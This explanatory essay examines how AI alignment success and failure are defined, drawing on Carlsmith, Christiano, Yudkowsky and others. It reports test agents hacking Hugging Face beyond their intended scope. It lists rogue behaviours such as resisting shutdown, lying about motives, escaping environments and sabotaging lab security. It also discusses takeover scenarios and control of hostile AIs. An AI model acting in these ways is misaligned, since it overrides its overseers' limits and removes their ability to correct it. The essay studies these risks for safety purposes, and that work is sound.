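# How to define success and failure in AI alignment

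## Why the meaning of success is disputed

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The *alignment problem* is the central difficulty of getting highly capable AI systems to do this, and above all not to seek power against the wishes of their designers and users. Researchers often speak of "solving" this problem or failing at it, but they disagree about what either would look like. Some define success as an AI system with the right motives, others as a world in which humans still hold power, and others as a future that goes about as well as it could have gone.

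Most of the dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and particularly about superintelligent agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an AI agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. A language model that only answers questions hardly qualifies, but a developer can turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. Companies have a strong reason to build such agents, because if they can carry out complex plans on their own, they can do work that companies now pay people to do.

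### Why power is useful for almost any goal

A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches the robot off. The same is true of nearly any other task, so an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, information and computing power are also useful for nearly any task. Agents with very different final goals (the things they value for their own sake) thus share many intermediate goals, most of which are forms of power. This pattern is called *instrumental convergence*.

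Tarsney formalises the idea with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Because the agent's goals are unknown, Tarsney draws this function at random, without favouring any outcome. A goal is convergent if an agent drawn this way is more likely than not to pursue it. A toy case shows why power tends to be convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one action keeps three of them within reach while another leads straight to the fourth. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent has a three-in-four chance of choosing the first action. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but also proves that many choices are not between more power and less, and that the theory predicts nothing about these until one knows the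 agent's goals. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an agent, this does not show, as is often assumed, that the agent would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too. AI systems might have similar scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine itself a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons.

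That is weak evidence, because what a model says about an imagined case may not match what it does partway through a hard task. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended scope but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The incident does not refute Thorstad, who disputes a claim about catastrophic degrees of power-seeking. Paul Christiano and Rob Wiblin, an AI researcher and a podcast host who published the text of Christiano's November 2026 lectures, liken the hack to an attempted AI takeover, but say that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

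So the usefulness of power is only part of the story, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay of February 2025, tries to supply the rest. The AI must make plans, and those plans must drive its behaviour. It must care about consequences far enough ahead to get the power and use it. And *going rogue*, which means seeking power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended, must look better to it overall than its best legitimate option. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. She weighs how much she wants the money for a life on the run (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears the ways it could go wrong (failure aversion) and how content she is with her present job (satisfaction). If *p* is her chance of success, a simple way to write the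 condition for stealing is:

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Instrumental convergence concerns one of these terms, ambition, which the others can easily outweigh when the odds of success are even. But as an AI becomes so capable that a bid for power is nearly certain to succeed, *p* approaches 1 and the fear of failure no longer matters. If the AI also has many routes to power, it can probably find one to which its inhibitions hardly apply, and then even a mild preference for having power is enough to make it try. Carlsmith reconstructs the classic argument for worry this way, and it fits Tarsney's finding about agents within reach of near-absolute power. Carlsmith thinks that humanity should try to avoid facing a single AI with that kind of advantage, and may well succeed.

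### Three things that "success" can describe

A definition of alignment has to say what must match which standard. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three answers in the research literature. Much of the machine learning field calls a model aligned if it reliably does the tasks its developers set. Researchers who study AI's social effects apply the term to deployed systems in their real-world settings and ask whether they worsen undesirable social trends. A third group, worried about AI takeover, uses it to mean that very capable future systems do not steer the world towards bad ends. These aims can conflict. For example, making a model state fewer falsehoods is progress for the developer and may spare the public some misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures,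 because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

The meaning of success also depends on what is being judged. Success may be a property of an AI system. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines alignment as such a property. An AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes gets that wrong. A system has this property from the start, whatever happens later.

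Success may also be a state of the world: who is alive, who holds power, what people are able to do. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts it as failure if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, and sorts the other outcomes largely by whether people can access the benefits of superintelligence. Whether an AI system is aligned does not determine whether the outcome is good. Großmann argues that an aligned system can do harm by accident and that a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, just as its users would have wished. If Transformers later did society severe harm, judging alignment by results would mean reclassifying the AI as misaligned many years after the invention. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, locates the main danger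 in the raw power that superintelligence confers, and in easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than in AI that slips out of control. If that is right, disaster could happen even with perfectly obedient AI. Conversely, the world has so far avoided losing control to superintelligence without having to align one, because nobody has built one.

In the widest sense, success depends on the value of the whole future, over centuries or far longer, compared with what it might have been. Philosophers use the term *existential catastrophe* for the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Wars, bad laws and missed opportunities all affect success in this sense, and no AI engineer can prevent them all. Carlsmith would exclude such broad concerns from the definition ("It is not for us to solve the whole future"), even though Carlsmith's ultimate goal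 is a good trajectory for civilisation, with safe AI help as a step towards it. Someone can care most about the value of the future and still want a narrower term for the technical work.

### How the odds depend on the definition

Christiano's estimates are useful here because they cover several of these outcomes at once. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI on people's judgements of its output, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In 2023 Christiano posted a list of personal probabilities, using "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The right-hand column below shows the remainder.

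| What counts as failure | Christiano's probability in 2023 | Chance of avoiding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 78% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 80% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 54% |

The same person with the same beliefs could thus put the chance of success near 80% or barely above 50%, depending on the definition. The two higher figures are close but measure different outcomes. Of the 20 points for mass death, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. In the remaining 11 points for takeover, most people are still alive ten years later. The 46% consists of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other ways of spoiling the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments, so more than half of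 the irreversible damage involved no AI takeover. Christiano warned that these were best guesses that changed from day to day and were good to about half a significant figure.

In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, although he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and turn out safe. Two months later, in the lectures he published with Wiblin, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports a remark that there is "material risk" even within six to 18 months.

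Press accounts of the lectures are easy to reduce to "50%", but that figure is conditional. Christiano put the risk at something like a coin flip if developers build AI in the quickest and easiest way they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, and says that no such number is based on a quantitative model or reference class. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a risk for the coming year alone that is nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go as fast as they can without precautions that slow them down. Christiano also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

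In 2023 Christiano had already put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, so the gap between the 22% and the coin flip does not mean the estimate has doubled. The conditions on the two 50% estimates are not quite the same, but the clearest change is in how soon Christiano expects the danger.

The meaning of "takeover" has also shifted slightly. In 2023 it meant a world governed by AI systems, where humans had failed to build AI that shared their values or cared a lot about helping them. The 2026 lectures describe AI systems that pursue goals, are in control, and can't be stopped by any human, including the US president. If both definitions are read literally, a benevolent AI ruler counts as a takeover only under the newer one.

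### Seven test futures

Probabilities cannot show which definition is right, but imagined cases can help because they fix the facts and leave only the judgement open. The seven cases below vary who holds power, how they got it, how people fare and how much good the technology does. Carlsmith discusses cases similar to several of these, including a superintelligence that is safe only for mathematical research and a totalitarian regime that has superintelligence serving it.

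1. Rogue AIs take power, and nearly everyone dies.
2. Rogue AIs take power, and humans live on in comfort without any say in how the world runs.
3. Humans, whom nobody has forced or deceived, hand the economy and the government to obedient AIs. In time they can no longer take them back.
4. Governments ban superintelligence for good, and the ban holds.
5. Superintelligence exists, but people can use it safely only for mathematics.
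6. One ruler commands obedient superintelligence and uses it for selfish ends.
7. People widely share safe superintelligent help, but the future reaches only a small part of what was possible.

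## Loss of control as failure, and the kinds of outcome that avoid it

Carlsmith's two tests are whether rogue AIs end up dominant and whether people can access the benefits of superintelligence. The tests are linked because pursuing the benefits creates the danger. Agents able to cure diseases and end poverty might also be able to seize power. In *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the introduction to a series of essays, Carlsmith describes the problem as getting the benefits safely while developers have reasons to build ever more capable agents and to do so before their rivals.

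### Four conditions and five safe outcomes

Carlsmith builds his account from four conditions:

- Safety: the world avoids loss of control, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead.
- Benefits: people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: someone has built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people are able to safely elicit the main beneficial capabilities of those agents.

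Eliciting a capability means getting the performance that an AI would give if it tried its best to do the task in the desired way. Doing so safely means doing it without the AI going rogue. Under this narrow definition, if terrorists use an obedient AI to make a weapon, that is a disaster but not a failure of Safety. Carlsmith grants that "control" might be a better word, but some researchers already use it for measures that leave an AI no way to cause a catastrophe. Safety also includes cases where an AI could cause one but does not want to.

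Failure depends only on Safety, so people who lose control have failed, whatever else they achieved. An outcome with Safety but not Benefits is a *costly non-failure*, and an outcome with both is a *victory*. Carlsmith aims for victory but thinks people should accept a costly non-failure if they have to.

Creation and Elicitation divide the safe outcomes differently, by how people dealt with superintelligent agents. People *avoided* the alignment problem if they never built any such agents. They *handled* it if they built some but could not safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities, perhaps because the agents were safe only for a few tasks or in very restrictive surroundings. They *solved* it if all four conditions hold.

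Once Safety is in place, the other three conditions could in principle hold or fail in eight combinations. Nobody can elicit anything from agents that do not exist, which removes two of them. Carlsmith also treats safe elicitation as a form of access, so Elicitation without Benefits is impossible, which removes one more. That leaves five:

| | Costly non-failure | Victory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding (no superintelligent agents) | Possible: today's world, or a ban with nothing to make up for the lost benefits | Possible: narrower AIs or enhanced humans supply roughly the same benefits |
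| Handling (agents exist, but people cannot safely elicit their main beneficial capabilities) | Possible: the agents sit in a secure box and nobody ever interacts with them | Possible: the agents do only mathematics, and people get the other benefits from other AIs |
| Solving (agents exist, and people can safely elicit those capabilities) | Impossible | Possible: superintelligent agents safely do medical research and advise governments when people ask |

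All five outcomes assume Safety. Rogue AIs could in principle take over before anyone built a superintelligence, and that would still be a failure under Carlsmith's definitions.

### When an AI has gone rogue

An AI can go rogue by seeking power, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or abilities, manipulating its own training, escaping the environment it runs in, taking resources without permission, or helping other AIs do any of these things. Humans lose control when such behaviour happens on a large scale and neither they nor better-behaved AIs correct it.

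An AI has gone rogue only if neither its designer nor its user intended its behaviour. So if a user tells an AI to help stage a coup and it obeys, it has not gone rogue, even if the company that built it did not intend this.

Carlsmith mostly has in mind flagrant cases that nearly everyone involved would recognise as horribly wrong as they happened. In a September 2025 talk, he compared the danger to a robot rebellion or a coup, and said he was not talking about gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without a revolt. He counts it as a failure if humans permanently lose their power against their will, and doesn't think extinction is the central issue.

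Such a revolt need not be a joint effort. Carlsmith argues that many AIs could seek power for their own separate reasons, fighting and trading among themselves, until humans had none left. Rivalry among AIs would therefore not necessarily keep them in check, as some people hope. He compares this to the way humans as a species came to have far more power than chimpanzees, although no single human has taken over the world and humans never united to subdue other species. When an audience member objected that humans never rose up against chimpanzees in a single event, Carlsmith agreed and said the analogy had many other limits. It shows only that one group can lose out without any conspiracy against it, and leaves open how likely this is with AI. Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" because "AI takeover" suggests a single coordinated attempt.

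Rogue AIs may also have got much of their power from people who gave it willingly. At one extreme, an AI escapes while a laboratory is still testing it under tight security, and takes over the world. At the other, people have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies, and some of those AIs turn on them. Carlsmith counts both as loss of control. He does not count the earlier, voluntary transfer of power as loss of control, though other writers do, but he warns that it makes a later revolt easier. For instance, AIs that do most of a laboratory's security work are well placed to sabotage it.

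### Edge cases

If rogue AIs take over only part of civilisation, Carlsmith calls it a loss of control over that part, but not a full loss of control. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, an earlier version of his account from August 2024, draws the line more exactly. It still counts as a takeover if AIs control nearly all future resources and humans keep a tiny share. But if some humans side with the AIs, end up with a meaningful share of power and can still pursue roughly the values they had before, the outcome is not a full AI takeover, though it may be very bad for other reasons.

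Carlsmith's treatment of AI that people build to do harm is harder to accept. If a doomsday cult designs an AI to destroy the world, the AI behaves just as a rogue one might, but it is not rogue, because it is doing what its makers intended. If it succeeds, Safety holds because no rogue AI has taken over, and Benefits fails because nobody is alive to use the benefits. Taken literally, the definitions therefore make human extinction a costly non-failure. Carlsmith could fairly answer that this is misuse, which is not the problem he set out to define. But anyone estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone will have to add such cases to the failures he defines.

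Behaviour can also start out as intended and become rogue. If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army and wants it to seize a neighbour's territory, the invasion is not rogue behaviour, but the general goes rogue if it then refuses to hand the army back when the dictator asks.

Sometimes it is unclear what an AI's designers intended. AI companies write long documents about how their models should behave, and the wording may have implications that the designers never considered. Carlsmith imagines a document which implies that the AI should lie about its own safety-relevant properties if it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. There may be no clear answer to whether the designers intended that, just as it can be unclear what the founders of the United States intended their constitution to imply about some modern technology. But if the wording implied that the AI should start killing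 all humans, Carlsmith would call that behaviour unintended, because the designers would obviously have rejected it had they thought of it. He thinks it often suffices to prevent behaviour that users or designers would strongly reject after only a little reflection.

Carlsmith takes a similar view of manipulation. An AI might persuade someone so powerfully that it is hard to say whether it acted legitimately, but he thinks that preventing the flagrant cases would achieve a lot, and that borderline manipulation is often less harmful because it is borderline. One commenter on his notes sees much more danger, arguing that a true superintelligence would be in charge even if it only gave advice, because its advice could change the person who took it, and through that person the world, in a wholly unexpected direction. If that is right, the borderline cases could decide who controls the future.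 Carlsmith allows that some edge cases may have very high stakes, perhaps even existential. For these, he thinks people must either work out in advance what behaviour they want or build AIs that can refine ideas such as "manipulation" in ways people would endorse.

### What access to the main benefits requires

Benefits requires that some humans have access to superintelligent-level help, or something close to it, and be able to use it for good ends. The condition still holds if they could have cured cancer with it but never tried, or if the only people with access are the rulers of a totalitarian state who use it mostly for bad ends. Requiring only the ability limits the definition to the technical work, as intended.

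The word "main" allows for some drawbacks. In the 2024 notes, Carlsmith was willing to accept some delay, or AIs that run 10% slower. But he would regard safety measures that made an AI a thousand times slower to use as a very serious problem that could quickly undermine Benefits. He sets no threshold between the two. He also notes that a person may care more about some benefits, such as superintelligent advice, than about others, such as better video games. So two people could agree on every fact about an outcome and still disagree about whether it was a victory or a costly non-failure.

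Carlsmith counts only the benefits of a *minimal superintelligence*, one that only just qualifies as far better than human experts across the board. The condition excludes any further benefits from more powerful systems, and any that would require giving an AI unlimited freedom, such as letting it rule the world without ever accepting correction.

People may be able to get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents. They might use AIs that have no goals of their own, agents that are very capable in only a few areas, or agents that care only about the short term. They might run large numbers of fast agents that are only somewhat better than humans, which Carlsmith in 2024 thought could plausibly supply a great many of the benefits at notably lower risk. Or they might enhance human minds with brain-computer interfaces, biological changes or *emulations*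 (working copies of human brains in software, which he counts as humans). How closely these substitutes match a superintelligence depends on the task. If the slowest part of curing cancer is waiting for experimental results, a superintelligence may not finish much sooner than a fast AI that is slightly more capable than humans. But the superintelligence might design better experiments or learn more from limited data.

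Advocates of *tool AI* want developers to stop short of systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith agreed that these safer tools might provide many of the same benefits, but guessed that people would have to give up more than the advocates tend to hope. If that guess is right, avoiding the problem is less likely to end in victory.

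He cares most about what he calls *transition benefits*, meaning help with getting safely to a world of advanced AI. A well-directed superintelligence could design the next generation of AI systems and make sure they were safe, or tell people that it could not. It could also help people improve cooperation between governments, deal with other urgent threats such as less cautious developers, and think through hard ethical and philosophical questions before making decisions that are difficult to undo.

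These benefits matter so much to Carlsmith because he does not expect people to settle the future in advance. He wants them to have excellent help with problems that nobody can yet solve, and to understand their situation as well as possible before they hand more of it over to AIs. He also sees a case for aiming at an earlier milestone, which is safe help from AIs that fall short of superintelligence but could still radically improve the prospects for safety. A costly non-failure may therefore mean giving up more than cures and wealth, because people would also lose some of the help they might need to stay safe.

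### How the account changed after 2024

In the 2024 notes, Carlsmith aimed to avoid a "bad" takeover, which he described as one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of an AI's designers and users. He had to specify "bad" because some thinkers hope for a good takeover. A reader tested the idea by asking whether AIs would have taken over if society gave them legal rights and they lawfully acquired most of the wealth and political power over time. In this case, most of the AIs have strange, alien goals, but humans continue to thrive.

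Carlsmith replied that the AIs in the reader's example had taken over. He defined an AI takeover as any outcome in which AIs that do not directly descend from human minds have most of the power or resources. He considered a takeover bad if the AIs strongly violated human cooperative norms while taking over, such as by using violence or breaking laws, or if the future ended up very low in value. The reader's AIs had obeyed the law, so whether their takeover was bad depended on what their alien goals would lead to. Carlsmith added that the exchange was pushing him a little towards judging takeovers only by their method.

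By 2025 Carlsmith had gone further in that direction. Under his newer definition, if people voluntarily give AIs enough power to run civilisation and the AIs never go rogue, there is no loss of control, even if the future is worthless. He now thinks that people who work on alignment have often confused the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that AIs with power bring about good outcomes. The newer definition is easier to apply, because nobody has to judge the value of the distant future to decide whether people have lost control. But it no longer counts one way of losing nearly everything of value as failure.

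The change also affects AIs that seize power and then govern well. In the notes, Carlsmith listed four ways to avoid a bad takeover: keep AIs from ever being in a position to take over, make sure they do not try, make sure their attempts fail, or accept a takeover and ensure that it is somehow all right. He called the last an extreme last resort. Under the 2025 definition, that option still counts as failure if the AIs are rogue and dominate the planet, however kind they turn out to be. But if the designers meant the AI to take power, it is not rogue and there is no loss of control.

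The definition of solving the problem also became stricter. In 2024 it required people to elicit "some significant portion" of the main benefits from their superintelligent agents, but by 2025 they had to be able to elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities. Suppose the agents can safely do a good deal of science but little else, and emulated humans supply the remaining benefits. That could have counted as a solution in 2024, but under the later wording it looks more like handling the problem. In the notes, "handling" had covered every outcome in which people built superintelligent agents and avoided a bad takeover, so a solution was one way of handling the problem.

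### Whether control without good motives is a solution

Another reader of the notes thought the definition mixed up alignment with other things. Suppose a superintelligent agent really tries to help, but people lose the benefits through misuse or a catastrophic failure to cooperate. The reader took Carlsmith to mean that alignment would still be unsolved, which seemed wrong to them. Carlsmith answered that people only need access to the benefits, so neither misuse nor a failure to use them has to count against a solution.

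The reader's other objection is harder to answer. People might get good work out of a superintelligence that hated them by watching it constantly and leaving it no way to rebel. This would count as a solution under the 2024 definition. The reader wanted to add a requirement that people avoid takeover without using control that would be very intense by the standard of what is acceptable to do to humans today.

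In reply, Carlsmith distinguished between control, which influences the options an AI has, and alignment, which influences the options it is motivated to choose. Good outcomes in the real world almost always depend on both. In an example from his earlier work, Carlsmith hires a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. This need not be a problem, because Carlsmith pays Bob, keeps him away from the company bank account and can rely on social and legal pressures to make theft less attractive. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have been too quick to assume that limiting an AI's options is hopeless, and that its motives must therefore be good enough for any situation and any amount of power.

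He conceded that it seems "a bit weird" to call the problem solved if the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their captors at the first decent opportunity. He suggested that perhaps his real concern is existential risk from power-seeking AI, and that he should call it that. But he was reluctant to judge the treatment of AIs by the standard for humans, because AIs might not have interests that matter morally, or might have very different ones. Those questions trouble him a good deal, but he thought they were best treated separately. The 2025 essay still defines success by whether people can safely elicit what an AI can do, whatever its motives.

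Motives still matter, however. If people solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense, some superintelligent AIs will, given the options they actually face, choose to help make the next generation safe. Two worlds in the same cell of the table can also have very different prospects, because a world that depends on guarding against hostile AIs may not stay safe for as long as one whose AIs are willing to help. Carlsmith points out that if Bob were a better hacker, the precautions around the bank account might fail without anyone knowing.

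### Whether safety without benefits can last

The world currently has Safety without Benefits, but it still faces the threat of losing control. Any costly non-failure has the same weakness. If people have avoided the problem, someone may still build superintelligent agents later. Unless people prevent that forever, they will eventually either handle the problem, solve it, or fail. If they are already handling it without the main benefits, they may lack the help they need to stay safe.

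In the 2026 essay, written in a personal capacity while working for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith treats both a global pause and a focus on tool AI mainly as temporary measures that give people time to make more progress on safety. Neither seems to him well suited to be permanent, partly because AI methods keep improving. He cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused and a rival with a tenth of its computing power carried on, the rival would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A rival with a hundredth of the computing power would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that automates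 research could speed it up again.

Governments can find chips and data centres fairly easily, but not secret research groups. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of holding off world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. He is much less hopeful about a pause of several decades. To be sure nobody was doing forbidden research, governments would need a degree of surveillance that he finds very frightening in itself. He also thinks the loss of benefits could be catastrophic if a costly non-failure became permanent.

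Some readers of the 2024 notes doubted that the better outcomes would last either. One commenter asked what would stop someone from making a wild superintelligence after another developer had made a tame one. The commenter concluded that people would have to take over the world anyway, either through a human government that permanently regulates or bans all unsafe AI, or through a tame superintelligence that does the job itself. Another argued that AI under human control would be unstable because, when rivals can multiply their own intelligence and productive capacity and hide what they are doing, the most vicious eventually wins unless drastic safeguards prevent it.

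Under Carlsmith's definitions, people could solve the problem and still lose control soon afterwards, if a rogue AI was already loose or reckless competitors had far more power than they did. He leaves the demand for lasting safety to stricter standards. His kind of solution would guarantee that somebody has safe superintelligent help before humans lose control, which is a real advantage but may come too late.

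### Verdicts on the seven futures

Applied to the seven test futures, Carlsmith's rules give these results:

| Future | Verdict | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Rogue AIs take power and nearly everyone dies | Failure | Nothing |
| 2. Rogue AIs take power and humans live in comfort without a say | Failure | Nothing |
| 3. Humans hand everything to obedient AIs and cannot take it back | Not a failure | Whether it is a victory depends on what people can still ask of the AIs |
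| 4. A permanent ban on superintelligence | Costly non-failure, by avoiding | A victory if people get most of the benefits in other ways |
| 5. Superintelligence that is safe only for mathematics | Costly non-failure, by handling | A victory if people get the remaining benefits in other ways |
| 6. One selfish ruler with obedient superintelligence | Victory | A costly non-failure if the ruler cannot elicit the main benefits |
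| 7. Widely shared, safe superintelligent help, but little of what was possible | Victory | Nothing |

The hardest verdict to accept is that the tyranny in future 6 counts as a victory, like future 7. The ruler is human, the AIs do as the ruler intends, and the ruler could use them to cure diseases tomorrow. This would be true even if the ruler had used the AIs to seize power. A free and peaceful society under a permanent ban, by contrast, has only a costly non-failure. Carlsmith accepts that a victory on the alignment problem can be bad overall. His labels describe whether people kept control from rogue AIs and what they could do with superintelligence, and they don't rank futures from worse to better.

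Whether Future 3 counts as a loss of control depends on why people can no longer take back the economy and the government. If they ask and the AIs refuse, then the AIs have gone rogue, like the general who keeps the army, and because they already run everything, humans have lost control. If the AIs really are obedient, there has been no loss of control, since people gave up their power willingly, and something else must be stopping them from taking it back. Perhaps nobody understands the institutions well enough to run them any more, or everything would collapse if anyone tried.

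The classification then depends on how much people can still tell the AIs to do. If someone can ask for a cure for a disease and get it, humans have access to the benefits, and future 3 is a victory even though they will never govern themselves again. If nobody can direct the AIs to do such things, humans have lost access, and the outcome is a costly non-failure. Taken literally, this would be so even if the AIs, following instructions from long ago, kept everyone healthy and rich, and people enjoyed many of the benefits without being able to choose them. "Costly" is an odd word for that. Carlsmith wrote his definition for cases where people have access and do not use it, and it fits badly when people receive benefits without having access.

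The verdict may also change over time. People who can hand a whole economy to obedient AIs can presumably already get superintelligent help from them, so they may well have had a victory on the day of the handover and lost it later. In the 2024 notes, Carlsmith thought it plausible that AIs would eventually run the world in some sense, but he wanted people to have safe superintelligent help first and to use it to make that change wisely and fairly. Future 3 might result from such a plan, or from people handing the AIs one task after another because it was convenient, and his categories do not distinguish between the two.

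## Lower and higher bars for success

Some researchers would accept less than Carlsmith's definition of a solution requires, and others demand more. Any ranking of these standards from least to most demanding is rough, because they concern different things, such as how many people die, what an AI is trying to do, or how long safety lasts. A system may therefore meet a demanding standard but fail an easier one.

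### A powerful system that leaves survivors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's best-known pessimists, sets the lowest bar. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of his 2022 essay, he says he would accept a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. AGI here means roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities or more. Taken literally, his standard would allow a system certain to kill 900 million people. At one point he sets the bar even lower, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

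Yudkowsky does not think such outcomes are good. He sets the bar there because he thinks a powerful AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nearly all the difficulty is in bringing the risk down from near-certainty. In his view, a team that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is wrong, and the risk falls slowly as people work on it, a project could pass his test with most of the work still to do.

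The bar is much higher on capability. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A system that is safe only because it is weak would not stop them. The AGI must therefore carry out a *pivotal act*, a large but limited action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He does not recommend this, and says an act requiring slightly less power would be enough. But an AI that could burn all GPUs could also kill everyone, so its safety would have to come from its design. Yudkowsky denies that a weak, harmless AI could carry out any pivotal act.

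Even a successful pivotal act might not end the danger. In a 2019 online discussion of such plans, one participant pointed out that whoever shut down every rival project would own an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, that many governments would want it, and that the act itself would have made world politics less stable. In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith declined to define success as completing a single minimal task with better than even odds of survival, because he wanted a definition closer to solving the whole problem.

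### An AI that is trying to help

Christiano's *intent alignment* concerns only what an AI is trying to do. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. The assistant is still aligned if it buys apples because it mistakenly believes the employer likes them best. Learning that the employer prefers oranges would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI should also try to ask questions when its operator would want it to, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the interruption would be.

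An intent-aligned AI may make far worse mistakes than buying the wrong fruit. Christiano allows that it might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Intent alignment therefore does not guarantee any outcome. The first superintelligence could be intent-aligned and still, by an honest mistake, bring about future 1, in which rogue AIs kill nearly everyone.

Christiano keeps the definition narrow because he thinks that errors of fact or ethics are much less urgent than an AI working against its operator, and probably need quite different techniques. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he illustrated the urgent problem with the stock example of an AI that wants lots of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. He also admits that the definition is very imprecise. A trained system may pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training,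 just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making that their aim. It is even harder to say exactly what an operator "wants".

An outcome can meet either Carlsmith's standard or Christiano's while failing the other. A hostile superintelligence that works well under guard can count as a solution under Carlsmith's standard, but it is not aligned in Christiano's sense, which deliberately excludes methods such as locking the AI in a secure box. If a well-meaning superintelligence mistakenly lets a rogue AI take over, Carlsmith's standard counts that as a failure, even though the superintelligence is aligned by Christiano's definition.

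### What Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith's definition of a solution requires only that somebody can safely get the main benefits from superintelligent agents before humans lose control. He also describes five stricter standards that this definition does not include.

*Near-term safety* adds the condition that humans do not lose control for some time afterwards, such as the first few decades. Carlsmith agrees that superintelligent help could be useful for this, but he thinks that aligning an AI is a separate job from using it, and some ways of stabilising the world, such as a lot of top-down control, frighten him. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is meant to achieve this sort of stability, so on this point the lowest bar requires more than Carlsmith does.

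*Permanent safety* also requires that the danger never return, either because people know how to keep building more powerful AIs safely or because nobody builds them. Carlsmith concedes that it sounds strange to say that people solved a problem and later failed at it. But he distrusts the wish for so much security because it seems to him like trying to control the future too tightly.

*Safety at all scales* also requires that people could safely go on to build the most powerful agents possible. Some people also want the same techniques to work at every level of capability. Carlsmith thinks humans should not try to plan for this now, because the first superintelligences could do nearly all the work of making their successors safe. If they tried their hardest and reported that they could not, humans would not have done better on their own. Those AIs would have to be willing to help, which his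 definition already assumes. He describes them as being in a *basin of corrigibility*, meaning that they want to keep later systems safe and useful too, even if their own values are imperfect.

*Fully competitive safety* also requires that careful developers can keep up with extremely reckless ones all the way to the most powerful AIs. The *alignment tax*, the extra cost in time, money or performance of making or using an AI safely, would have to be close to zero. Carlsmith requires only that it be low enough to avoid a loss of control, given the rivals who actually exist. A developer with a two-year lead might be able to spend a year of it on safety. He adds that most reckless developers also have reason to fear losing control, so better information and shared safety techniques could make them more careful. Because his definition does not include near-term safety, the tax needs to be low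 enough only until someone has safe superintelligent help.

*Complete alignment* is the most ambitious of the five. It requires superintelligent AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, and perhaps their philosophical views as well. Carlsmith does not think people need such AIs to get the main benefits of superintelligence.

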